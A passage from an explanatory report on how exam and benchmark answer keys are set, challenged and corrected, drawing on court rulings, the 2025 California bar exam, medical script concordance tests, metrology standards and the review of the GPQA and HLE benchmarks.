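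Later judges made answer keys harder to overturn. Justice Lokur (2017), in *Ran Vijay Singh v. State of U.P.*, held that any doubt should favour the examining authority. Justice Gupta (2018), in *U.P.P.S.C. v. Rahul Singh*, required the mistake to be glaring and apparent without inference. In February 2026, in *Jharkhand Public Service Commission v. The State of Jharkhand*, the Supreme Court of India applied the presumption to an exam for recruiting judges. It accepted that High Court judges may understand such questions better than most, but still told them not to act as "super-examiner" and sent the disputed keys to a committee. In August 2026 it set aside another High Court order, which had deleted three questions from a 2016 civil service exam, according to SCC Online's *Courts Can't act as "Expert of Experts" in Academic Matters*.

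One argument for restraint is that correcting a key can delay results. Lokur's judgment opens with "What a mess!" More than 36,000 people had taken an exam for teaching posts advertised in January 2009. A High Court judge worked through seven disputed questions himself and changed several keys. The examining board marked the papers again, and some candidates who had been successful no longer were. An expert then reviewed the same seven questions, which led to a third marking, and after eight years there was still no final result.

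Judges can also get the answers wrong. In an exception to the usual restraint, Justice Gavai (2025) ruled on six questions from a law school entrance exam in *Siddhi Sandeep Ladda v. Consortium of National Law Universities*. He accepted two answers to one question, deleted three questions and upheld the keys to the other two. He upheld one key that describes an agreement signed by a minor as "voidable", reasoning that candidates could work this out from the passage supplied. Indian law has treated such agreements as void since a Privy Council decision of 1903, so a candidate who knew the law was likely to lose the mark.

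Deference makes most sense when the examiners have done their own checking. In the case Gupta decided, 33 experts in two committees had reviewed the keys before publication. Candidates sent in 962 objections. Another committee of 26 spent two days reviewing them, and it deleted five questions and changed two keys. In the Kanpur case, as Gupta pointed out, nobody had checked the question-setter's answers.

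The ban on inference is harder to defend. It works for facts a judge can look up in a textbook, such as the yield of glycolysis. Lowen's objection to the pyramid question took several steps of geometry but was conclusive. An Indian court applying Gupta's wording could still have let the key stand. Almost no error in a FrontierMath answer would meet the same test, because showing it takes a long argument.

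Lokur also reasoned that a faulty question makes all candidates suffer equally, though he allowed that some might suffer more. This understates the unfairness of a wrong key, which helps some candidates and hurts others. Ann gains a mark from the error and Ben loses one, so if only one place is left, Ann gets it.

### Whose scores change

Once a court has found an error, it still has to decide who benefits from the correction. In the Kanpur case, each student who sued successfully received four marks per question, three for the right answer and one to refund the penalty. Nineteen more of them gained admission. The court allowed pending petitions to continue but barred new ones, so students who had lost the same marks but had not sued got nothing. The new academic year was days away, and the judges did not want to disrupt admissions again.

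Rescoring everyone is fairer but gets harder with time. A Korean appeals court cancelled the key to a geography question in October 2014, almost a year after the exam. The institute then recalculated the scores and universities admitted more students, which caused considerable confusion and led to suits for damages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If the Court Continues to Decide CSAT Answers*. In the 2021 biology case, the court ruled within a month, before most admissions decisions.

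In the corrections that worked best, candidates could see the question and its key and could file an objection. Either someone other than the question's writers ruled on the objection, or the proof was so clear that the writers conceded. The examiners then rescored everyone affected, including those who hadn't complained. AI models can't file objections, so a developer or an outside auditor who has access to the benchmark's items has to challenge the key.

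### The February 2025 California bar exam

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The State Bar wanted to save money by offering a remote exam, which the NCBE doesn't allow, so in August 2024 it hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new questions. That left six months to write and check them. The NCBE may take up to three years to write and check its own questions, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

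Kaplan wrote 117 of the 200 questions, and the State Bar took another 54 from its exam for first-year law students. ACS Ventures, the State Bar's statistical contractor, drafted the other 29 with ChatGPT. It had written 11 of these for a trial exam in November 2024 that was short of questions, and it added the other 18 when the State Bar noticed that some topics were missing. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS edited their structure but did not check the law.

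Panels drawn from 17 legal professionals reviewed all the questions without knowing who had written them. A single expert then checked the keys in all seven subjects, a job the NCBE gives to 14 people. The State Bar had tried out only 35 of the questions beforehand. Twelve days before the exam, the expert went through the full set again and marked six questions as possibly wrong in law. The State Bar had already printed the papers, so candidates still answered those six questions.

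After the exam, ACS found statistical problems in 40 questions. The State Bar removed 29 questions from scoring, including every question that weaker candidates had answered correctly more often than stronger ones, and all six that the expert had doubted. It kept 19 of the 40 questions ACS had flagged, partly to cover the required topics.

The statistics and the expert's review revealed different faults, so an exam that relied on only one of them would have scored questions that failed the other. All six questions the expert doubted had positive discrimination, and on one of them 90% of candidates had chosen the keyed answer. In his first review, he had made his own edits and then approved every question he saw that was later removed.

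ACS flagged 45% of the 29 questions drafted with AI, compared with 16% of Kaplan's and 15% of the first-year questions, according to the auditor's companion table, *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026). The use of ChatGPT may not fully explain the gap. Of the 29 questions, 18 were late additions on topics that the other sources had missed, and almost half of the 29 were on criminal law and procedure. Among the questions that were kept, those drafted with AI separated strong from weak candidates nearly as well as the rest, with an average discrimination of 0.18 compared with 0.21 for Kaplan's.

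ACS had drafted questions, run the review panels and then analysed which questions to drop. The auditor criticised this arrangement for creating the appearance of a conflict of interest. The State Bar's petition to the California Supreme Court lists the answer statistics for each removed question but not its text, so an outsider cannot judge the keys. On one property question, 68% of candidates chose A and 8% chose the keyed answer. If A was right, dropping the question denied about two thirds of candidates a mark they had earned.

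Removing the 29 questions raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section, a measure of how consistently it ranks candidates, from 0.87 to 0.89. The State Bar made much bigger adjustments because the exam software had crashed repeatedly. It estimated marks for questions that candidates had left blank, using their other answers. A panel of lawyers and law teachers had judged that a minimally competent lawyer should get 129 of the remaining 171 questions right. ACS recommended lowering this to 120, and the State Bar's examining committee lowered it to 114. The auditor found that the adjustments raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%. Because they were meant to make up for the crashes, the rise can't be used to estimate how many candidates would have failed because of the defective questions.

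## What do examiners do when experts disagree about the answer?

Licensing boards mostly keep questions that experts disagree about out of their exams. The American Board of Radiology's *Item Writers' Guide* (2023) tells question writers to avoid debatable practices and theories, along with subjects that may soon change. Each question needs at least one reference, which can't be controversial either, because the board will rely on it if someone challenges the key. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Exam Development Process*, a committee checks that each question has only one correct answer. If new guidelines mean that a question no longer has a single best answer when candidates take the exam, the board doesn't count it.

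This suits an exam with a pass mark, but doctors often have to act when the evidence is incomplete or the studies conflict, and an exam made up of settled questions can't test how well a candidate does that. Some medical schools have tried to test this skill by building the experts' disagreement into the marks.

### Scoring by the panel's votes

The script concordance test has no single right answer. Each question describes a case, a diagnosis or plan that the doctor is considering, and a new finding. The candidate says on a five-point scale how the finding changes matters. The "scripts" are the networks of knowledge that, on one theory of expertise, doctors use to interpret what they see. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out the usual scoring rule. The members of an expert panel take the test separately, and their answers become the key:

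credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample question about a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The doctor is considering a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. A CT scan without contrast dye then comes back normal. Suppose ten panel members vote as follows (the votes are invented).

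| The hypothesis becomes | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2: ruled out or almost ruled out | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| −1: less likely | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 0: neither more nor less likely | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1: more likely | 0 | 0 |
| +2: certain or almost certain | 0 | 0 |

A candidate's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Anyone who picked the panel's most popular answer every time would score 100%. The panel members score less because each is sometimes in the minority. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning by script concordance test* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) describes an exam at the University of Adelaide on which the expert panels averaged 79%. A candidate who scored 90% would not necessarily know more medicine than the panel, and might just be good at predicting its most popular answers.

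The Adelaide exam also shows that the format can handle only a little disagreement. The organisers dropped questions on which the panel was unanimous, because those involved no uncertainty. They also dropped questions on which the votes split into two groups or spread across the whole scale, and kept those where the votes lay within a point of the most popular answer. If half the experts think a finding supports a diagnosis and half think it counts against it, the question is left out, as it would be from a licensing exam.

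### The case against vote-based scoring

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) concluded that nobody should score tests this way. They argued that the rule makes the key logically inconsistent and that researchers had ignored how much keys vary from panel to panel. They also found that candidates on one published test could have scored much higher by never choosing the extreme answers, −2 and +2, and that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of them.

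The table above shows why extreme answers do badly. A candidate who reads the scan as most of the panel does, but tends to express views strongly, picks −2 and gets half a mark. Such losses would even out if −2 and +2 were often the most popular answers, but in two of the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, they were the most popular answers on only about 15% of the questions. Dropping unanimous questions probably lowers that share further, because a whole panel will agree about a finding strong enough to settle a diagnosis. The marks therefore partly reflect how candidates use the scale.

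Lubarsky and colleagues, who defend the format, replied that the test in the 2013 critique had a panel of only eight, too few for stable scores. They tried the same strategy on tests with larger panels.

| Test | Panel members | Average candidate | All answers 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59% | 52% | 36% |
| Neurology | 16 | 68% | 53% | 36% |
| General surgery | 21 | 68% | 52% | 43% |

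With these panels, answering 0 to every question no longer beats the average candidate. It still earns far more than guessing, and in radiation oncology it slightly beat the average medical student, who scored 51.6%. Lubarsky and colleagues accepted that this significantly threatened the test's validity, though they found no sign that real candidates were doing it.

Their remedy was to limit the number of questions whose most popular answer is 0. In the radiation oncology test, they had to remove 16 of 22 such questions before the strategy scored two standard deviations below average. They admit that this is a loss, because those questions test whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant finding. They also cite work by See, Tan and Lim, who found that avoiding extremes was no longer an advantage once extreme answers were the most popular on half the questions. With either remedy, examiners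 choose questions partly to suit the scoring rule, when they should choose them for their medical content.

The better evidence for the format is that scores rise with training. Residents in radiation oncology averaged 71%, almost 20 points more than the students. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, also asked students to write down their reasons. These agreed with the experts' reasons for more than 99% of the answers that earned credit, so the students were not just guessing. But both findings come from comparing candidates with the panel's opinion, and a student who has learned the panel's mistake will give the matching reason and earn credit.

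At Adelaide, 40 of the 158 questions had negative discrimination. With 132 students, some of that is chance, but the USMLE would not normally score such questions. Duggan and Charlin found that leaving them out did not change the number of students who failed. They recommend rereading questions with negative discrimination and removing only those that are flawed.

### Keys about conduct

A situational judgement test asks how someone should behave. A candidate might read about a student who smells alcohol on a colleague's breath before a ward round, then rate how appropriate each of several responses would be. No textbook lists the answers, so examiners create the key by asking people in the profession.

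*Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes how one such key was made. A group of 102 experts, including teachers, hospital staff and junior doctors, answered 112 scenarios as though they were applicants, and so did 20 medical student representatives. The organisers kept an item if at least 70% of the answers fell on the same side of the scale, appropriate or inappropriate. This removed 176 items, or 30% of the total, and left 412.

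Consensus is a better basis for an answer key on professional conduct than on diagnosis, because good conduct consists partly of what colleagues expect of each other. If nearly all of them think a student should speak up, their agreement helps make that the right answer, whereas agreement about what a scan shows can't make the reading accurate. Even on conduct, though, the consensus can change. Most American doctors in the early 1960s preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s almost all preferred to tell them. A test keyed by consensus in 1961 might well have marked candidates down for saying they would tell the patient.

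### Why the experts disagree

A split vote looks much the same whether the experts misclicked, misread the question or disagreed about the science. Examiners need to find the cause before they can respond usefully.

Experts sometimes choose an answer by mistake. Adelaide's panel members reported that they had sometimes clicked the wrong end of the scale and couldn't undo it, so the organisers deleted any answer that only one expert had given. This is quick, but it also deletes the answer of an expert who is alone in being right. Asking experts for their reasons is safer. Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026), in *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, had 16 physiotherapists justify each of their answers to 21 questions. In 37 of the 336 answers, the justification did not clearly fit the option chosen, although 20 of those justifications were too incomplete to judge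 with certainty. A statistical check for unexpected answers flagged 11 answers, but only three of them were among the 37, and it missed all six of the clearest mismatches.

One physiotherapist stood out in the statistics for repeatedly disagreeing with the rest of the panel. This person's reasons fitted the answers, so the problem was not carelessness. The disagreement was a reason to check the answers but did not show that they were wrong, so two researchers compared them with physiotherapy theory and clinical practice. Neither researcher saw the other's verdict, and both judged the answers wrong.

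Sometimes a large part of the panel is wrong. One Adelaide question concerned a patient who might have a blood clot in the lung. It asked how useful a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares where air and blood reach in the lungs, would be after a chest X-ray showed areas of collapse. The collapse makes the scan less accurate, and the local standard in that situation was a type of CT scan. Yet "more useful" and "less useful" earned about equal credit from the panel's votes, and the scoring rule would have given unacceptable answers up to 0.87 of a mark. Duggan and Charlin found that some of the experts didn't know about the loss of accuracy. They suggest that specialists lose touch with topics at the edge of their field, and that recent graduates might have done better. The question was sound and the evidence could settle it, so the organisers should have corrected the panel, but they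 left the question out.

In other cases, experts disagree because the question leaves out facts they need. One example of a flawed question in the NBME guide asks which signs are associated with ventricular septal defects, holes in the wall between the heart's lower chambers, in children. The answer depends on the defect's severity, the child's age and any treatment the child has had, so experts who make different assumptions give different answers. The question writer should add the missing facts and ask the panel again. If the experts then agree, their dispute was about the wording.

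Missing information seems to explain much of the disagreement in script concordance tests. Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, reviewed 15 cases with each of ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served on the panel for those cases, covering 150 answers. In 54 instances the expert would have gathered more data before considering the proposed action, and in 30 the expert would not ordinarily have considered it at all. Many also had their own hospital's equipment and limits in mind. Examiners can catch some of this by asking the panel which questions were confusing. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* describes a urology test whose makers did this and dropped 18 of 115 items as a result.

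None of these repairs resolves a real scientific dispute, because the experts read the question the same way, know the same studies and still draw different conclusions. An examiner can accept either answer, or ask something settled about the dispute, such as what a particular trial found or which result would count against one side. Partial credit is easiest to justify here, because the minority answer is defensible. But the number of experts who hold a view is a poor measure of how defensible it is, and a candidate who gives the minority answer gets a lower mark for an equally good argument.

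### How a panel reaches agreement

Panels that aim at a single answer generally do best to vote separately before they talk. The Delphi procedure, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, formalises this. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then circulates the answers and reasons, without names, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or reach a level of agreement the organisers set beforehand. The Indonesian test used only the first step, with separate answers and a threshold of 70%.

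The names stay hidden so that the experts judge each argument without knowing who made it. In experiments published in 1954, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave problems to American bomber crews and found that a crew was more likely to reject a correct answer from its gunner than one from its pilot. Exam committees have no formal ranks, but a junior specialist may still hesitate to contradict the person who wrote the textbook. An expert who has already written down an answer can't quietly drop it when a senior colleague speaks first.

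The Argentine gastroenterologists switched their answers in 30 of the 150 instances after reading their colleagues' reasoning, which they rated as moderately compelling on average. That study can't show whether the new answers were better, because the cases had no key apart from the panel. A coordinator who keeps the original votes can at least see whether the final agreement came from separate judgements or from one persuasive argument, and someone can then check that argument.

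Fournier and colleagues recommend panels of 15 for high-stakes script concordance tests, and say that reliability suffers below ten members and hardly improves above 20. These figures concern candidates' total scores, in which errors on individual questions partly cancel out, so the key to a single question is less reliable. Suppose 60% of all specialists favour one answer and 40% another. A randomly chosen panel of ten will put the less popular answer ahead about 17% of the time and split evenly another 20%. With 20 members, the less popular answer still leads in 13% of panels.

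This calculation assumes that each specialist would give the same answer on any day, but the gastroenterologists' agreement with their own answers from nine months earlier was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The study was small, with ten people and 15 cases, but if it is typical, the same panel would produce a noticeably different key a year later. There is less evidence on how far separate panels agree, and the lack of it was one of the complaints in the 2013 critique.

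### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Examiners who rely on consensus assume that a view most experts share is probably right. The usual defence is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two answers, and each expert is more likely than not to choose the right one, independently of the others. The majority is then more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority of a 15-member panel is right 95% of the time.

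Experts are independent here if one expert's mistake does not make another expert more likely to make the same mistake. Agreement is a problem when the experts would also agree if they were wrong, not when they agree because they have all seen the truth. Suppose A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, and ten experts, each 70% reliable, all choose A.

- If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1.
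- If they trained in three departments, and everyone from a department gives the answer taught there, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1.
- If all ten took the answer from the same textbook, the odds are 7 to 3, exactly as for one expert.

The vote is ten to zero in each case. HLE's ampule question, which has a misleading slide, may be similar to the textbook case. The same caution applies when specialists from one small field confirm a GPQA key, or when laboratories using the same method report the same value.

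The theorem also needs experts who are more likely than not to be right on the specific question, and their general record doesn't guarantee that. Questions usually reach a panel because somebody has disputed them, and hard ones often depend on exceptions. An expert who answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly may answer only 40% of these correctly. A majority of 15 such experts would be right 21% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

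Examiners can test a consensus better by asking experts where their answers come from than by counting them. Ten experts who cite the same guideline amount to one source, which an examiner can read. Agreement is stronger evidence when one expert reasons from trial data and another from the underlying physiology, because a mistake in one line of reasoning is unlikely to appear in the other. A lone dissenter should also have to give reasons, which may be conclusive, as Daniel Lowen's were about the PSAT pyramids.

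## How do measurement laboratories assign a value nobody knows exactly?

Laboratories that test blood for vitamin D can check their methods on frozen human serum from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Nobody knows exactly how much vitamin D the serum contains. For one breakdown product of the vitamin, an indicator of kidney disease, NIST gives a value of 3.06 nanograms per gram, plus or minus 0.11.

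Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, publish a value along with their remaining doubt about it, whereas an exam committee has to settle on an answer and mark everyone by it. *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) describes exact knowledge of a true value as "beyond human reach" and explains how NIST assigns values anyway. NIST (2021) has since replaced this guide with a newer edition.

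### Uncertainty and traceability

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, publishes the field's standard vocabulary and its main manual, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). The vocabulary defines the measurand as the quantity someone intends to measure. JCGM defines *measurement uncertainty* as a number, zero or higher, that describes the spread of the values a laboratory attributes to the measurand based on its evidence. The ±0.11 on the serum is one way of stating this uncertainty.

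A laboratory can estimate part of the uncertainty from the scatter of repeated readings, which the GUM calls a Type A evaluation. Repetition doesn't reveal errors that affect every reading equally, such as those from a balance that always reads slightly heavy. To estimate the uncertainty from these errors, the laboratory usually has to rely on calibration records, published data or experience, which is a Type B evaluation. Type B estimates therefore depend partly on expert judgment.

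JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" connects it to a reference. For example, a hospital might use a manufacturer's solution to calibrate the instrument that measures a patient's vitamin D. The manufacturer would have compared that solution with one from NIST, which NIST made by weighing out material of known purity on balances calibrated against the kilogram.

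Each comparison adds some uncertainty. In an example from Beauchamp and colleagues, a laboratory measures the NIST serum as if it were an unknown sample. It gets 3.06, exactly the certified figure, but its own uncertainty is 0.24 because its calibration is uncertain too.

JCGM notes that traceability does not guarantee that a result is free of mistakes or that its uncertainty is small enough for the purpose. But a critic can at least see from the documented chain which comparisons to repeat.

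### How a material gets its certificate

A reference material is a substance or object that is uniform and stable enough to serve as a standard. ISO 17034, the international standard for producers of these materials, requires them to assess both properties. The work starts with defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. Beauchamp and colleagues contrast "concentration of chromium in water" with the mass fraction of hexavalent chromium in industrial effluent, measured by a named government method, which is much harder to misinterpret.

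The producer then tests whether the material is the same throughout the batch and whether it stays the same in transit and storage. It also measures the value itself. The companion guidance, ISO 33405, combines the uncertainties from these steps:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Here u₁ is the uncertainty from measuring the value, u₂ from differences between bottles, and u₃ from possible changes over time. For example, if these were 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, the total would be about 0.13. Producers usually print twice the total as an approximate 95% range, which in this example is ±0.25.

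NIST relies on a single method only when it has some independent confirmation. Beauchamp and colleagues call the belief that certain methods are always accurate "unrealistically trusting". To certify a batch of benzoic acid, NIST measured its purity by two unrelated methods, one based on the electric charge needed to neutralise the acid and the other on nuclear magnetic resonance. It also tested for water, ash, solvents and related compounds, and subtracted the amounts it found from the total. The results agreed closely, and NIST certified the acid's purity at 999.92 ± 0.05 milligrams per gram.

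NIST reserves the word "certified" for values in which it has the highest confidence, after investigating or accounting for every known or suspected source of bias. Its staff must believe that the quantity being measured is well defined, that the material is uniform and stable, and that the value is accurate, traceable and properly documented. If they seriously doubt the definition, the uniformity or the stability, NIST publishes no value. If only the accuracy, traceability or documentation falls short, it may publish a non-certified value. Laboratories can use such a value to see whether two methods agree, but NIST doesn't present it as the truth. NIST also gives more detail about how it obtained a non-certified value than a certified one, because any valid method should reproduce a certified value.

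Most certificates have an expiry date. NIST keeps checking its materials, reviews the data when a customer complains, and suspends sales if a certified value becomes suspect. It can also downgrade a value to non-certified, and it records the change in the certificate's revision history. Land found that benchmark makers usually leave their answer keys unchanged after release.

### Setting the key to a proficiency test

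A proficiency test is an exam for laboratories. The organiser sends them all samples of the same material and scores their results against an assigned value, which serves as the key. ISO 13528, the statistical standard for these tests, lists five ways to set the assigned value. The table illustrates them with lead in drinking water and shows the nearest equivalent for a benchmark answer key.

| Basis of the assigned value | What the organiser does | Nearest equivalent for an answer key |
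|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Adds a weighed amount of lead to pure water | The author starts from the answer, for example by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors |
| Certified reference | Compares the water with a certified material | The author uses an answer that an authority has already established |
| One expert laboratory | Has one laboratory measure the water by a reference method | One specialist works out the answer |
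| Consensus of expert laboratories | Combines results from laboratories of proven skill | Several specialists solve the question separately |
| Consensus of participants | Averages the participants' results in a way that limits the effect of outliers | The test-takers' most popular answer becomes the key |

Unlike a value known from formulation, a consensus value depends entirely on what the participants report. If most participants use a method that misses some of the lead, the assigned value will be too low and the few laboratories that measure correctly will look wrong. The standard therefore has organisers compare a consensus with an independent reference value where they can, and ISO (2005) already had a clause on this comparison.

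Each laboratory's result, x, becomes a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

X is the assigned value, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser uses to judge participants. A score beyond ±2 is a warning, and one beyond ±3 calls for action. The score treats X as exact, so an uncertain X can make a good laboratory look bad. ISO (2022) has a clause on limiting this risk. Its guideline is that the standard uncertainty of the assigned value, u, should be below 0.3σ. If u is larger, the organiser can look for a better assigned value or use an adjusted score:

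z′ = (x − X) / √(σ² + u²)

When u is at the limit of 0.3σ, the new denominator is σ × √1.09, or about 1.04σ. Ignoring the uncertainty when u is below that limit therefore changes a score by no more than about 4%.

Suppose the assigned value for lead is 10.0 micrograms per litre, σ is 1.0, and a laboratory reports 12.1. Its z-score is 2.1, which triggers a warning. If the assigned value is a consensus of 12 participants whose results had a standard deviation of 1.2, calculated so that outliers have little effect, the standard's formula gives u = 1.25 × 1.2/√12, or 0.43. This is above the limit of 0.3, so the organiser adjusts the score to 2.1/√(1 + 0.43²), or 1.93, and the laboratory no longer gets a warning. With 36 participants and the same spread, u falls to 0.25 and the organiser can use the ordinary score.

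The formula reflects only the scatter among laboratories. If all 36 used the same faulty method, u would still be 0.25, however far the consensus was from the true value.

### Overconfidence about physical constants

Physicists have often underestimated their own errors. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the estimated error. He thought the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" did.

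In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Psychologists find the same overconfidence when they ask people to give a range for a quantity they don't know.

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with a probable error of 4, meaning he gave the true value an even chance of lying within 4 km/s of his figure. Particle Data Group (2026) lists 299,792.458 km/s as the exact value, about 16 km/s higher than Birge's. If Birge had judged the uncertainty correctly, he would have been that far off only about once in 180 attempts.

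Several measurements between 1935 and 1941 had converged on Birge's figure, perhaps because of a bandwagon effect. Experimenters look harder for mistakes when their results differ from the accepted value than when they agree. Specialists who see a benchmark's key before they check it could likewise be less thorough when they agree with it.

Better instruments haven't removed the problem. Grégis (2022), in *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement*, quotes the 2018 recommended value of the gravitational constant, G, as 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, with an uncertainty of 0.00015 in the leading number, or 22 parts per million. The Rydberg constant, which physicists use to calculate the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, has an uncertainty of about two parts in a trillion.

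Gravity between laboratory-sized objects is very weak, so tiny disturbances can spoil a measurement of G. In 2010 a team at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, published 6.67234 ± 0.00014. In 2013 a team at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures published 6.67545 ± 0.00018. The gap is nearly 14 times their combined uncertainty, so at least one team had missed an effect far larger than its stated uncertainty. The JILA team's later revision narrowed the gap but did not close it. The committee that recommended the 2018 value multiplied the stated uncertainties of all 16 results it used by 3.9 to make the results consistent.

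These cases show that skilled people who try hard to estimate their own errors can still miss the largest one, even when their colleagues agree with them. A question writer who is "95% sure" of a key has usually made much less effort to look for errors. The cases don't show how often experts are wrong about exam questions.

### Answers that are either right or wrong

Many benchmark answers are names or choices, so they can't have error bars. Metrologists use the term "nominal property" for a property whose values have no natural order, such as species, and they say it is examined, not measured. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry defines *examination uncertainty* as the fraction of examined values that differ from a reference value. If the reference is B and one examination in ten gives something else, the uncertainty is 10%. A laboratory might report that a urine sample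 contains *E. coli* with 20% uncertainty, and add that *Salmonella* and *Shigella* are the most likely alternatives.

The idea is moving into general metrology. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties, with entries for examination uncertainty and examination traceability. ISO 13528 also covers some judgments of this kind. According to a note in BSI's *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*, the British listing of ISO 13528, organisers can use the standard's procedures to assess expert opinion if they can compare the opinions objectively with a reference value or a consensus.

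The natural replacement for an error bar on an answer key is the probability that the key is right. This is hard to estimate because IUPAC's fraction requires a reference value, and on a frontier question the key in doubt may be the only one available. Auditors can, however, estimate the average probability across a benchmark. Suppose outside experts carefully solve 100 randomly chosen questions from a large benchmark and find eight wrong keys. Each remaining key then has about a 92% chance of being right, with a 95% range of roughly 85% to 96%. But this figure is the same for a short calculation and for a claim about what snakeflies eat, and its accuracy depends on the auditors' own answers being right.

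When NIST certifies what something is, it uses three levels of confidence rather than probabilities. "Highest confidence" means there is enough evidence and no unresolved ambiguity or contradiction. "Confident" means some ambiguities remain but NIST can explain them. The lowest level is "no confidence". NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level, and the relevant scientific community decides how much evidence is enough. A benchmark could grade its answer keys in a similar way.

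One NIST material contains 96 different DNA sequences. Two analysts independently evaluated the sequencing data. NIST resolved conflicts in the results by running two more sequencing experiments on different equipment, whereas an exam committee might have taken a vote.

Metrologists still disagree about whether uncertainty has to be a number. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a proposal to redefine it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave their opinion at a 2025 webinar. Two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The vocabulary group kept the existing definition in its draft. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue from historical measurements of the speed of light that investigating what might be wrong with a result is valuable even if it doesn't produce a number. If they are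 right, it is useful for benchmark authors to list the ways a key might fail even when they can't put a probability on it.

Traceability is harder to apply to benchmark keys, though some discrete answers can be traced to a reference. NIST sells a material that it identifies by DNA as *Ginkgo biloba*, and biologists can trace such an identification to sequences from the type specimen, the individual that fixes what a species name refers to. HLE's ampule question had a much shorter chain, from the key to a pharmacopeia chapter, and reviewers found the error by following it. Most benchmark keys are supported only by the author's rationale, with no record that anyone compared the answer with an independent standard.

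Collecting more expert answers also can't remove doubt that comes from the question itself. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty and counts it as part of measurement uncertainty. A hundred chemists could agree on every fact about oganesson and still disagree about whether a few artificial atoms are "terrestrial matter".

Metrologists can sometimes avoid this problem by making a measurement procedure part of a quantity's definition. The pH and Rockwell hardness scales work this way, and Beauchamp and colleagues treat the result of the agreed procedure as the true value. NIST's documentation must then tell users where to find that procedure. Question writers can do something similar. Adding "completely" to MMLU's question about the factors of 36 − 9x² would cut its three defensible answers to one.

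## How are the keys of expert-written AI benchmarks made, and how many are wrong?

Specialists wrote the questions in GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath, and other specialists reviewed them before release, but the reviewers' tasks varied a great deal. GPQA reviewers answered each question before they saw the key, as candidates do in a USMLE pretest. HLE reviewers could approve a question without solving it. FrontierMath reviewers worked on problems that can take a researcher days, and they missed most of the errors that a later audit found.

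### GPQA

Rein and colleagues hired 61 freelancers who had or were pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. A writer submitted a question with four options and an explanation of the key. Another specialist in the same field answered it, then read the explanation and suggested changes. After the writer revised the question, a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it, with access to the web.

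Writers earned bonuses when the specialists answered correctly and when the non-specialists didn't. A wrong key would usually cost its writer a bonus, because the specialists would disagree with it.

The Diamond subset, the 198 questions on which most developers now report scores, has stricter requirements. Both specialists had to agree with the key, and most of the non-specialists had to get the question wrong. Rein and colleagues relaxed the agreement requirement slightly for specialists who answered wrongly but accepted the explanation after reading it.

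Keeping only the questions on which two specialists both give the keyed answer without having seen it can remove nearly all wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong. Each specialist gives the keyed answer 74% of the time when it is right, the GPQA specialists' score after allowing for mistakes they recognised, and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If the specialists' mistakes are independent, about 520 correctly keyed questions pass, along with an expected 0.5 wrongly keyed ones. But if both specialists share the writer's misconception on half of the wrongly keyed questions, about 25 wrong keys pass, and the error rate among the questions kept is 4.6%, only slightly below the original 5%.

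### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers recruited far more widely. Phan and colleagues count nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

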